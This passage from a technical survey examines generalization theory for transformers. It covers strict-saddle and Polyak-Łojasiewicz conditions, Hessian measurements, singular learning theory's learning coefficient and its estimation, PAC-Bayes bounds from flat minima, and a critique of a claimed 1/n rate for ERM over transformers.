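A standard attention head violates the Morse condition. Multiplying W_Q by a positive number c and dividing W_K by c leaves every score unchanged, so each minimum lies on a curve of equally good parameters, and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along that curve. The model abx has the same symmetry and still satisfies quadratic growth. The symmetry therefore prevents this theorem from applying, but it does not necessarily make learning slow.

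### Strict saddles

Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Fast Rates for Empirical Risk Minimization of Strict Saddle Problems*, require every local minimum to be global and every point to have a gradient of length at least τ, a Hessian eigenvalue of −γ or lower, or a nearby minimum around which the function is strongly convex with constant μ. If the training loss satisfies these conditions with high probability and n exceeds both G/τ and L/γ, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most 2G²/(μn), regardless of the number of parameters.

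The proof compares the ERM solution ŵ with the solution ŵᵢ found after removing example i.

1. At ŵᵢ, the gradients of the other examples cancel. The full training gradient comes from example i alone, so its length is at most G/n, which is below τ.
2. For the same reason, no Hessian eigenvalue of the training loss at ŵᵢ is below −L/n, so none reaches −γ.
3. Only the third case remains, so ŵᵢ lies in a strongly convex neighbourhood of a minimum. Since all minima have equal training loss, we can take this one to be ŵ. The training loss at ŵᵢ is then higher by at least (μ/2)·‖ŵᵢ − ŵ‖².
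4. Let Dᵢ be the increase in the loss on example i when ŵᵢ replaces ŵ. The training loss rises by at most Dᵢ/n, because ŵᵢ is best on the other examples, and Dᵢ is at most G·‖ŵᵢ − ŵ‖. Combining these inequalities gives Dᵢ ≤ 2G²/(μn).

Averaged over i, Dᵢ compares the loss on unseen examples with the loss on training examples, and its expected value bounds the excess risk.

The condition is often easier to check on the true risk, but the bound then gains a factor of p. The sample size needed for an excess risk of ε becomes p·(G/τ² + L/γ² + L/(με)), up to logarithms.

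Their main example is principal component analysis, which looks for the direction in which the data vary most. If u is a solution, so is −u, so the problem is not convex. If the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix exceeds the second by g, then about 1/g² + 1/(gε) examples are enough, compared with 1/ε² in general. For g = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is 10,100 examples instead of a million, with constants and logarithms set to one. For g = 0.001 the advantage disappears, because two different directions are then almost equally good.

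### Uniform localised convergence

Mei and colleagues' bound on the gradient error is the same at every θ. Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, replace it with a bound that shrinks near θ*, a method they call uniform localised convergence. They divide the parameter set into shells whose radii double, bound the error in each shell, and add up the failure probabilities. The number of shells grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the largest radius to the smallest, so this typically adds a term of order log log n to the bound. The method gives every function an error bound that depends on its own distance from the best one, whereas local Rademacher complexity gives a single critical radius for the whole class.

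For gradients, the method shows that the sampling error at θ differs from the error at θ* by at most order L·‖θ − θ*‖·√(p/n). Here L bounds how fast the random gradients vary with θ, including their tails. Suppose the true risk satisfies PL with a single minimiser, and the training gradient is zero at θ̂. Up to constants, the true gradient there is then at most

s/√n + L·‖θ̂ − θ*‖·√(p/n),

where s² is the expected squared length of a single example's gradient at θ*. Under PL, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ is at most the length of the true gradient divided by μ. Once n is well above L²p/μ², the second term is therefore less than half the left-hand side. We can absorb it, which leaves a gradient of order s/√n and, by PL again, an excess risk of order s²/(μn).

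Xu and Zeevi prove this with a factor of log(1/δ), both for approximate stationary points of the training loss and for gradient descent that starts close enough to θ*. From the results of Mei and colleagues, they derive a bound of order K²·p·log n·log(1/δ)/(μn), where K measures the gradient noise over the whole parameter set. Their own bound replaces K²·p·log n with s², which depends only on the gradient noise at θ*.

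The dimension p now appears explicitly only in the required sample size, but s² can also grow with p, since a gradient with more coordinates is usually longer. In their example of a single unit that predicts σ(θ·x) for an increasing function σ, the bound is proportional to p times the risk at θ*.

That example also shows how large the required sample can be. It assumes the model is well-specified, and its PL constant is proportional to the cube of the smallest slope of σ. Let σ be the sigmoid, with random signs as inputs and squared errors of at most 1. If θ·x stays between −1 and 1, L²p/μ² is about 106 examples per parameter. If θ·x ranges from −5 to 5, it is about 70 billion per parameter. Both figures exclude the theorem's own constant.

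Lei and Tang, in *Learning Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Nonconvex Objectives*, instead assume PL for the training loss on every possible sample. Stochastic gradient descent then has an excess risk of order p/n, up to logarithmic factors, after about n steps. Without PL, they show only that the average squared gradient of the true risk is at most of order √(p/n), and a small gradient does not imply a low risk.

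| Result | Condition | Imposed on | Excess risk, logarithms omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Strongly Morse | True risk | p/n, relative to the matching minimum |
| Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz | Strict saddle | Training loss | 1/n |
| Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz | Strict saddle | True risk | p/n |
| Xu and Zeevi | PL | True risk | s²/(μn), once n exceeds order L²p/μ² |
| Lei and Tang | PL | Training loss, every sample | p/n |

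None of these theorems, as stated, covers transformers. Xu and Zeevi list models that satisfy PL, in some cases only near the minimum, including matrix factorisation, networks with one hidden layer and residual networks with linear activations. They also mention empirical evidence that deep networks might satisfy it in large neighbourhoods of global minimisers. PL cannot hold everywhere for typical deep feed-forward networks because, as Karimi and colleagues point out, they have non-optimal stationary points.

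### A second minimum far away

Curvature at one minimum cannot rule out another minimum with almost the same risk elsewhere, and such near-ties are what make ERM slow. The earlier class f(x) = θˣ, with inputs 1 and 2 equally likely, is smooth enough to show this. As before, y is 1 at x = 2, and ±1 with mean m at x = 1. Up to a constant, the risk is

½(θ − m)² + ½(θ² − 1)².

For m = 0.01, the risk has minima near 0.71 and −0.71, with a local maximum between them. Its second derivative is 6θ² − 1, which is about 2 at both minima and −1 at the maximum, so the risk is strongly Morse with good constants. The risk is only 0.014 higher at the negative minimum than at the positive one, and the squared distance between them is 2. Quadratic growth over the whole interval therefore requires μ to be at most 0.014, although the curvature at the positive minimum is 2.

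We saw earlier that the chance of choosing the wrong minimum adds about 0.0034 to ERM's expected excess risk at n = 10,000, while the error in locating the right minimum adds only about 1/n, or 0.0001. The theorem of Mei and colleagues applies here and pairs up all three critical points once n is large enough, but it does not determine which of the two training minima is lower.

PL and the strict-saddle condition both exclude this example because its second minimum is not global. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz can relax their condition to require only that the risk at every local minimum be within ε/2 of optimal. Here ε must then be at least 0.028, twice the excess risk at the wrong minimum. They also note that, without any condition on the values of the local minima, their argument still guarantees that the learner's risk is within ε of the risk at some local minimum.

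Gradient descent may reach the same minimum consistently despite sampling noise, but that minimum may be the worse one. If it starts at θ = 0.1 with small steps, it moves to the positive minimum in almost every sample of 10,000. Suppose m is −0.01, so the negative minimum is better. The excess risk relative to the best θ in the starting basin still falls as 1/n, but the excess risk relative to f* levels off at 0.014. A local theorem about a trained transformer would have the same limitation unless we also knew that training had reached the best basin.

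### Curvature of the training loss

The growth condition is about the true risk, but researchers usually measure the Hessian of the training loss, whose curvature can be very different. In a linear regression with 1,000 uncorrelated features and 100 examples, the true risk is equally curved in every direction, but the training loss is flat in at least 900 of them.

The two Hessians converge as the amount of data grows, but the smallest eigenvalues are the hardest to estimate. For a billion parameters and a trillion independent examples, √(p·log n/n) is about 0.17. Under the bound of Mei and colleagues, with the remaining constants set to one, a training eigenvalue of 0.1 could therefore correspond to a true eigenvalue of zero or below. The bound must hold uniformly over θ because θ was fitted to the same data.

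*What's in a Tree?* (2026), which studies language through hierarchical models of short word sequences, splits the Hessian of the log loss into two parts. The first combines the derivatives of the model's logits (its scores before softmax) with a factor that shrinks as the predictions become more confident. The second depends on the errors in the predicted probabilities and vanishes at the optimum of a well-specified model. For a yes-or-no prediction, the confidence factor is p(1 − p), where p is now the predicted probability. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If a model has memorised its training examples but makes uncertain predictions on new ones, its training loss can therefore be much flatter than its risk. In a misspecified model, the second part remains and can make the curvature negative.

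### Measured Hessians of transformers

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers never write it out. Instead, they estimate the distribution of its eigenvalues by multiplying it by chosen vectors, which takes only a few gradient calculations per vector.

Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes a persistent pattern in trained networks, in which many Hessian eigenvalues cluster near zero and a few isolated ones are large. The paper explains the pattern as the remains of a nearby, highly symmetric configuration and applies this explanation to transformers, among other models. The cluster near zero is evidence that neither strong convexity near the solution nor the strongly Morse condition holds with a useful constant. Quadratic growth and PL could still hold, because they allow flat directions, though only along the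 set of minimisers.

*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) compares transformer variants by their largest Hessian eigenvalue and the average of all eigenvalues, both measured at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The largest eigenvalue gives a lower bound on the smoothness constant L, but the growth constant μ depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalues, which can't be determined from either statistic. If the average is 0.01, for instance, every eigenvalue could be 0.01, or 99% of them could be zero.

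*WinQ* (2026) estimates the whole distribution for language models while training them to work with low-precision weights. The estimate uses 200,000 tokens from the training data, so it describes the training loss. The paper studies training near saddle points, where the theorems about minima don't apply.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extend such estimates to open models with up to 100 billion parameters. They approximate each Hessian-vector product by moving the weights slightly in both directions along the vector and comparing the gradients. They estimate the error in each product at about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training. Errors of this size matter little for the large eigenvalues but can hide the small ones that determine μ. They also find that a common shortcut, which ignores interactions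 between blocks of parameters, can give errors as large as the quantity being estimated, so a growth constant calculated with it would be unreliable.

Even an exact Hessian would not determine the exponent β in the flat directions. The second derivative at θ = 0 is zero for a risk of θ⁴, where β is 1/2, but it is also zero for a parameter that has no effect on the predictions and so adds nothing to the excess risk.

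## Flat and degenerate minima

### Why minima are rarely isolated

The minima of a transformer's loss are almost never isolated points, because many parameter settings compute the same function. The earlier rescaling of W_Q and W_K is one example. More generally, we can multiply W_Q by any invertible k × k matrix C, such as a rotation, and W_K by the transpose of C⁻¹ without changing the product W_QW_Kᵀ. Since C has k² entries, the head's parameters can move in k² independent directions without affecting its output. The value and output matrices also enter as a product, so they add a similar number of directions.

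An unused head adds many more. If its output matrix is zero, its queries, keys and values can take any values.

The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in each of these directions. This breaks the usual quadratic approximation, which measures the flatness of a minimum by the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that this measure is ill-defined for neural networks.

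In mild cases, we can ignore the symmetries and count the remaining directions. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves that this works for polynomial networks at certain points. This approach fails for the model f(x) = abx when x = ±1 and the best slope is zero. The excess risk is then a²b², and the minimisers are the two axes. At the origin, where the axes cross, every second derivative is zero, but the risk still rises when a and b are both nonzero, so we cannot drop either parameter.

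### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed, replaces curvature with volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters whose risk is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and under conditions that smooth models usually meet, it behaves like

V(ε) ≈ constant·ε^λ·(log(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is smaller for more degenerate minima, and m is its multiplicity. Halving ε shrinks V(ε) by a factor of about 2^λ, so specifying a good enough parameter takes about λ more bits.

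Take two parameters between −1 and 1. If the excess risk is w₁² + w₂², the good parameters form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. If the excess risk is w₁²w₂², they satisfy |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε. This region is a cross with curved edges, and its area is

4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers 0.008% of the square and the cross covers 5.6%.

A model is regular if each parameter setting gives a different function and the Hessian at the minimum has only positive eigenvalues. For a regular model with d parameters, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Other models are singular, and their λ can be much smaller.

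To compute λ in general, we change to coordinates u in which the excess risk is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)⋯, times a positive function. A theorem of algebraic geometry guarantees that such coordinates exist. If the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by |u₁^h₁·u₂^h₂⋯|, then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of indices j that attain it.

The cross already has the right form, with k₁ = k₂ = 1, so λ is 1/2 and occurs twice. For the disc, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv changes the excess risk to u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a small neural network with the excess risk (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. The network has three parameters, but λ is 3/4 instead of 3/2.

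### The error of a Bayesian learner

The learning coefficient determines how fast a Bayesian learner improves under log loss. Like the earlier Bayesian mixtures, this learner predicts with an average density, weighting each parameter in proportion to its prior density times the likelihood of the data. A short calculation that ignores sampling noise gives the rate.

1. After n examples, the likelihood of a parameter with excess risk r is about exp(−nr) times that of the best one.
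2. Averaged over the prior, this factor is roughly the share of parameters with r below 1/n, which is n^(−λ) up to logarithms.
3. The negative logarithm of that average, λ·log n, is the learner's total excess loss when it predicts the n examples one at a time, each from those before it.
4. The excess loss on the next example is therefore about λ·(log(n + 1) − log n), or λ/n.

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, proves that the expected excess loss is λ/n to leading order, under a condition discussed below. For a regular model, the leading term is d/(2n).

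The one-head example is singular when the labels are pure noise with variance 1. Its parameters are the readout w and the attention weight p, and its excess log loss is half the squared distance from zero, or ½w²(p² + (1 − p)²). This loss vanishes when w = 0, whatever p is, so only w contributes to the learning coefficient and λ = 1/2. With n = 10,000, the Bayesian learner has an expected excess loss of about 0.00005, compared with 0.0001 for a regular model with two parameters. If the true function has two positive coefficients, the model is regular and λ = 1. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the data distribution, and the rate λ/n applies to a fixed distribution.

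The Bayesian learner is improper, but a single draw from the posterior (the reweighted distribution) stays inside the class. The draw's expected excess loss is (λ + ν)/n, where ν measures how much log-probabilities vary across the posterior. In a regular, well-specified model, λ and ν both equal d/2, so a single draw has twice the excess loss of the posterior average.

### Relatively finite variance

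These results require a condition called relatively finite variance. For some c > 0 and every parameter close to the minimum,

E[excess loss] ≥ c·E[(excess loss)²].

This is the Bernstein condition with constant 1/c, restricted to the neighbourhood of the minimisers. The theory also assumes that all minimisers give the same density, which excludes ties between different functions. The constant c may depend on the distribution and can be arbitrarily small near a tie.

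Watanabe notes that the condition holds if the class contains the true distribution or if the model is regular. It can fail when the model is both misspecified and singular.

The 2010 paper uses a closely related condition, that the excess risk of a density is at least a constant times its divergence from the best density in the class. For regression with normal noise, this divergence is half the squared distance between the two functions, so the condition becomes the inequality between squared distance and excess risk that every convex class satisfies.

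Watanabe gives a counterexample with one parameter, a. The data follow a standard normal distribution in the plane, centred at the origin, and the model shifts the centre to (a, √(1 − a² + a⁴)). For small a, this curve stays close to the unit circle, so its points are almost equally far from the true centre. The excess log loss has mean a⁴/2, which is smallest at a = 0, but its second moment is about a². The ratio of the second moment to the mean is about 2/a², which grows without bound as a approaches 0. This could not happen if the set of centres were convex.

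The learning coefficient λ here is 1/4, half that of a regular model with one parameter, but the minimum is harder to learn than λ/n would suggest. Sampling noise moves the estimate of a by about n^(−1/6), and the excess risk of ERM falls only as n^(−2/3), the rate found earlier for a risk that grows like θ⁴. At n = 10,000, the excess risk is about 0.0004, whereas λ/n is 0.000025.

A single posterior draw has the same n^(−2/3) rate. The posterior average beats the best density in the class by an amount of the same order because it doesn't have to lie on the curve.

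Degeneracy can therefore reduce the constant in a 1/n rate, but only when the variance condition guarantees that rate. Transformers trained on text are singular and almost certainly misspecified, and the condition can fail for models that are both. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is to assume the condition for real data.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

Exact learning coefficients are known for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists results for deep linear networks and some networks with one hidden layer, and derives only upper bounds in other cases. For transformers, researchers estimate a local version, λ(w*), which is based only on the volume in a ball around a particular minimum w*. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), enlarging the ball can lower λ(w*) but cannot raise it.

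The estimator of Lau and colleagues starts at the trained parameters and takes noisy gradient steps, with a weak pull back towards w*. After a settling period, the steps approximately sample parameters w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·Rₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where β = 1/log n and γ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in training loss above its value at w*. This works because the volume grows as ε^λ. Without the pull, the sampled excess loss r then has a density proportional to r^(λ−1)·exp(−nβr), whose mean is λ/(nβ). A parameter with a quadratic effect contributes 1/2 to the estimate, and an idle one contributes nothing.

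Lau and colleagues tested the method on 545 deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Such a network only multiplies matrices, and a theorem by Aoyagi gives its learning coefficient. The estimates were close to the true values, including at minima that training had found. On a small ReLU network, the minibatch sampler agreed with a slower one that uses the full gradient. Rescaling two layers of another ReLU network in opposite directions over eight orders of magnitude left the estimates constant, although the sampler's steps had to be adjusted to match the scaling.

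The estimator is sensitive to the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler explores too little and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the estimate is too high or the sampler diverges. The deep linear networks were also well-specified by construction, so these checks did not test the misspecified case.

For a ReLU network with 1.86 million parameters trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the estimates of λ were around 1,000. If λ were exactly 1,000 and the asymptotic formula λ/n applied, it would give 0.017. The regular formula, d/(2n), gives 15.5, which is useless because guessing uniformly among ten digits has a log loss of only 2.3.

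### Measurements in transformers

Lau and colleagues also trained a language model with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 3,355,016 parameters on about 5 billion tokens. The estimated coefficients were similar across ten training runs, and each was a small fraction of the parameter count. The symmetries described above explain little of this gap. If each of the 16 heads has size 32, the symmetries account for about 33,000 directions, which is 1% of the parameter count.

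Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate during the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression transformer with about 50,000. Plateaus in the curve divided the language model's training into five stages. The model learned which tokens follow which in the first stage, then common longer phrases, and later a mechanism for continuing patterns seen earlier in the text. In the regression model, Hessian statistics did not show the same clear boundaries as the estimate.

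The coefficient is strictly defined only at a local minimum, and most checkpoints during training are not minima. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates by using a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint. Their evidence links degeneracy to changes in what the model computes, but they did not measure how excess risk falls with sample size.

Larger models have no known λ to compare with, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used compression as an independent check on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They prove that, in a well-specified model, a code that first describes the parameters and then the data can come within about λ·log n of the ideal length. So a model with a larger λ should be harder to compress.

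The experiments were consistent with this, as models with higher estimates generally tolerated less compression before their loss rose by a set amount. When compression meant storing weights with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports using the estimates to compare models, but it does not calibrate the estimates' absolute size, which a numerical value of λ/n would require.

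Estimates for small parts of a network can be less reliable. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) found that the sampler converged for a whole small network and for its blocks, but not for individual directions.

### PAC-Bayes bounds from flat minima

The formula λ/n is asymptotic and comes with no sample size at which it becomes accurate. PAC-Bayes bounds hold at every sample size. They concern a distribution ρ over parameters and compare it with a prior φ that the learner fixes before seeing the data. For losses between 0 and 1, a 1999 bound by McAllester limits the gap between the average risk and the average training loss under ρ to order

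√((KL(ρ‖φ) + log(n/δ))/n),

where KL(ρ‖φ) is the relative entropy, a measure of how far ρ has moved from the prior.

Flatness affects the bound through the choice of ρ. Suppose ρ is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ centred at the trained parameters θ̂, and the prior is the same distribution centred at zero. The relative entropy is then ‖θ̂‖²/(2σ²), and sampling parameters from ρ raises the average training loss by about σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. This trace is small at a flat minimum, so we can choose a larger σ, which reduces the relative entropy, without raising the loss much.

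One weakness of the trace as a measure of complexity is that it can differ between parameter settings that give the same function. In the model abx with excess risk (ab − 1)², the trace is 2(a² + b²), which equals 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both settings, because smooth, invertible changes of parameters do not affect it. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also shows, for the networks it studies, that a bound covering every minimum whose trace is below a given threshold becomes vacuous once the threshold is large enough.

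Under a Bernstein-type variance condition, the penalty is proportional to KL/n rather than to its square root. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, combine this with Watanabe's volume formula. Their learner draws parameters with probability proportional to the prior times exp(−ωn·Rₙ), for some ω > 0, and its average excess risk is at most of order λ·log n/n. With λ = 1,000, n = 1,000,000 and constants set to one, this is 0.014. Without the variance condition, the corresponding slow bound is the square root of this, 0.12.

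In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive a PAC-Bayes bound for a small transformer that has two single-head attention layers with a feed-forward layer between them. The targets are sums of ω parity functions on T bits. Each parity function depends on whether the number of ones among D chosen bits is even. They construct explicit weights that compute such a target exactly, with a Hessian trace of order ωD³ and a squared norm of order D³ + ωD·(log T)².

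They then assume that the trained transformer fits the training data perfectly and that neither its norm nor its average sharpness exceeds that of the construction. The bound for the trained transformer with random noise of size σ added to its weights is of order

σ²·(ωD³ + P) + √((D³ + ωD·(log T)²)/(σ²n)),

omitting the dependence on δ. P is the extra sharpness that the noise can cause.

For T = 20, ω = 10 and D = 2, the bound is informative at 8,192 examples if P is estimated numerically from the construction. With a fully theoretical bound on P, it needs about 2 billion examples to be informative, although there are only about a million different 20-bit inputs. Norm and sharpness were both about a hundred times lower in trained models than in the construction, which gives some empirical support to the assumption about them.

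If we ignore P and choose the best σ, which is of order n^(−1/6), the bound falls as n^(−1/3). This is slower than the slow rate of n^(−1/2), and a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as much data. The transformer may still learn faster than this, because the targets have no noise and the architecture can represent them exactly. In that setting, ERM over a finite class has a rate of 1/n.

### From posteriors to gradient training

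*Math for AI safety* (2026) states that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Gradient training returns a single parameter setting rather than averaging over a posterior. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) explains that, in singular models, maximum likelihood reaches a lower training loss than Bayesian learning but a higher risk. In the one-head example with pure noise, ERM has an excess log loss of about 0.9/n, compared with 0.5/n for the Bayesian learner. ERM picks the attention weight that best fits the noise, while the Bayesian learner averages over all the weights.

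The two also respond differently to parametrisation. Lau and colleagues consider a model that mixes two fixed functions, w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, with w between 0 and 1. Its learning coefficient λ is 1/2 if f₁ is the truth and 1/16 if f₂ is, because a uniform prior on w puts more than half its weight on mixtures with at least 99% of f₂. The class is the segment between f₁ and f₂, which is convex, and exact ERM over it does not depend on how w parametrises it. A low λ can therefore reflect a prior that happens to favour the right function, which does not help ERM.

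A Bayesian posterior may also concentrate near a degenerate minimum when another minimum has lower loss. To leading order, the posterior favours the minimum with the smaller value of n·Rₙ(w*) + λ(w*)·log n. If one minimum has a training loss 0.001 higher than another but a λ that is 100 lower, the posterior concentrates near the higher-loss minimum until n reaches about 1.4 million. A small local λ therefore does not guarantee a small excess risk relative to f*.

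Some evidence suggests that gradient training has a similar preference. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. Hoogland and colleagues cite experiments on small autoencoders in which Bayesian learning and SGD both jumped between solutions with different coefficients, but they say the general connection between the two is not yet understood.

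The local coefficient of a trained network can depend on the optimiser as well as on the architecture and the data. In one block of a small network, *Measuring Dead Directions* found a thirtyfold difference between the local coefficients of solutions reached by two common optimisers, SGD and AdamW.

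## What existing transformer bounds prove

Most published guarantees for transformers come from treating the architecture as a function class, estimating its size, and bounding the largest gap between training loss and risk. This gives a rate of 1/√n without using the curvature of the risk or the flatness of its minima. A few recent papers claim 1/n, but their theorems prove less than they seem to.

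### Bounds of order 1/√n

Trauger and Tewari (2023) bound single-layer transformers using the norms of their weight matrices, and Truong (2024) also uses the matrices' ranks. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes both bounds as relying on global measures of complexity and as independent of input sequence length. The bounds can avoid depending on length because softmax weights sum to 1, so an attention head returns a weighted average of value vectors, and the norm of that average never exceeds the largest norm among them.

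Li and colleagues reuse a lemma from Trauger and Tewari that shows where the rate comes from. Take all d × k matrices whose entries have absolute values summing to at most B, and apply them to vectors of length at most b. The logarithm of the covering number at accuracy ε is then at most

b²B²·log(2dk + 1)/ε².

An attention layer combines several such matrices through maps of bounded slope. To cover the layer, we cover each matrix finely enough and add the logarithms of the covering numbers, so the total is still of order 1/ε². To get the standard bound on Rademacher complexity, we integrate the square root of this total over ε and divide by √n. The square root is of order 1/ε, which integrates to a logarithm, so the bound is of order 1/√n up to logarithmic factors.

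He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, prove a bound of this kind for in-context regression. Each of m prompts contains t labelled examples and a query, and the labels are an exact linear function of the inputs, with new coefficients for each prompt. The complexity of their one-layer transformer is of order √(log t/(mt)), and trainable positional encodings add a term of order 1/√m. The general inequality that turns complexity into a guarantee adds 4c·√(2·log(4/δ)/m), where c is the largest possible loss and δ is the failure probability. With c = 1, δ = 0.05 and m = 10,000, that term alone is 0.12. It would remain even if the class had only one member, and it applies here even though the labels have no noise.

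So the 1/√m comes from the method of proof. Likewise, He and Xing's theorem shows only that positional encodings increase the upper bound on the gap between training loss and risk. They conclude that the gap itself grows, but the evidence for that comes from their simulations.

A 1/√n upper bound is compatible with fast learning. If we freeze everything in a single-layer transformer except a readout with 10 weights, the remaining class is convex, and for bounded data ERM has an excess risk of order 10/n. The 1/√n bound for the original class also applies to this smaller class, because the original contains it. Proving that learning is slow requires a lower bound, such as Mendelson's for targets near a tie.

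### A claimed 1/n rate for ERM

Li and colleagues aim to replace 1/√n with 1/n for ERM over single-head, multi-head and multi-layer transformers. Their tool is offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a quadratic penalty from the usual fit to random signs. Let V bound the size of the excess loss, κ the slope of the loss, and N(δ) the covering number of the class at accuracy δ. Their result for a single head bounds the expected excess risk by

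(4V/n)·(1 + log N(δ)) + 8κδ + approximation error.

For a class with p bounded parameters, the statistical part of the bound is of order p·log n/n when δ = 1/n. The theorem assumes neither a convex class nor the Bernstein condition, so it appears to contradict the lower bounds for non-convex classes, a conflict that comes from one step in the proof.

Write g for the excess loss of f on one example, relative to f*.

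1. ERM fits the sample at least as well as f*, so the sample average of g for f̂ is at most zero. Subtracting three times this average from the excess risk can only raise it. The excess risk is therefore at most the largest value, over the class, of the mean of g minus three times its sample average.
2. That quantity equals 2·(mean − average) − (mean + average).
3. If g always lies between 0 and V, then g is at least g²/V. The sum in the last bracket is therefore at least 1/V times the corresponding sum for g², which supplies the quadratic penalty.
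4. Random signs replace the difference between mean and average, and offset complexity bounds the result.

Step 3 fails if g can be negative. Li and colleagues define g as the conditional excess loss, which is the excess loss relative to f* averaged over the label at a given input. They take f* to be the best function in the class, and a function that is worse overall can still do better than f* on some inputs, which makes g negative there. If f* were the Bayes predictor, g would never be negative, because no prediction does better at any input.

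The noiseless version of the two-constants problem shows this. The class contains −1 and +1, and the target is 1 at half the inputs and −0.98 at the other half. The best constant is +1. The excess loss of −1 is 4 where the target is 1 and −3.92 where it is −0.98. Its mean is therefore 0.04 and its mean square is about 15.7, so step 3 would require V to be at least 392, although the excess loss never exceeds 4. Assuming that g is non-negative implies the Bernstein condition with a small constant, which this class does not satisfy.

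The bound that relies on this step is also false. Squared loss has a slope of at most 4 here, and the paper's formula gives V = 8. With two functions and δ = 0, the claimed bound is 54/n. If we move the target closer to the tie, to −0.998 on the second half of the inputs, ERM's expected excess risk at a million examples is about 0.00063, nearly twelve times the claimed bound of 0.000054.

The proof uses only bounded outputs and a bounded slope, so it would apply equally well to two constants, which are not a transformer. The theorem is also false as stated, because it fails for a class within its scope. It allows the activation σ(t) = t, which makes the single-head model a softmax attention layer with a linear readout and bounded weights. The lower bound of Lee and colleagues covers such a class, so for some bounded range of labels, every learner that returns a member of the class has a worst-case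 rate no better than 1/√n.

Changing the benchmark to the Bayes predictor fixes part of the problem. ERM is still compared with the best function in the class, whose average excess loss over the Bayes predictor is the approximation error A. Step 1 multiplies A by three, so the proof in the appendix ends with 3A, but the theorem states A. The same change from 3 to 1 appears in the results for unbounded inputs. The factor matters because a factor of 1 would make the bound a sharp oracle inequality, which ERM cannot satisfy at rate 1/n for every distribution.

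The proof also has a gap when the labels are noisy. ERM minimises the loss on the observed labels, while g is non-negative only after averaging over labels. The proof switches between the observed and averaged versions, which agree only when the labels are noiseless. For noisy bounded data under squared loss, we can use the margin assumption to give a valid proof of the same kind of non-sharp bound. To keep the factor at 1, we can replace ERM with the star algorithm, which is improper.

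### Counting functions by norm and by rank

Li and colleagues then estimate N(δ) for transformers in two ways. Their norm-based version starts from the lemma above, so log N(δ) is of order 1/δ². Substituting this into their own bound gives, with constants set to one,

1/(nδ²) + δ.

The best δ is of order n^(−1/3), and so is the bound. At a million examples the bound is about 0.019, which is worse than the slow rate of 0.001. The paper's theorem would give about 0.00003 for the same number of examples, because its proof takes the logarithm twice. The proof adds up the logarithms of the covering numbers, then treats the sum as the covering number itself, so the theorem contains log(1/δ²) instead of 1/δ².

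A more careful argument would combine many scales instead of one, but it still would not reach 1/n, because a log covering number of order 1/δ² is the borderline case α = 2 from the discussion of rich classes. In that case, even a convex class has a general rate of about 1/√n. This norm-based count does not depend on the number of parameters, but it cannot give a fast rate.

The constants in these bounds can grow exponentially with depth. Errors in one layer pass through all later ones, and each layer can multiply them by 5 when all the norm bounds and the slope of the activation are 1. Over twelve layers, this gives a factor of 244 million. The norm-based log covering number contains the square of this factor, about 6 × 10¹⁶. The single-layer theorems also contain the spectral norm of the whole input matrix, which is 32 for 1,024 identical tokens of norm 1, so they still depend on sequence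 length through the inputs. Using the largest token norm instead would remove this dependence.

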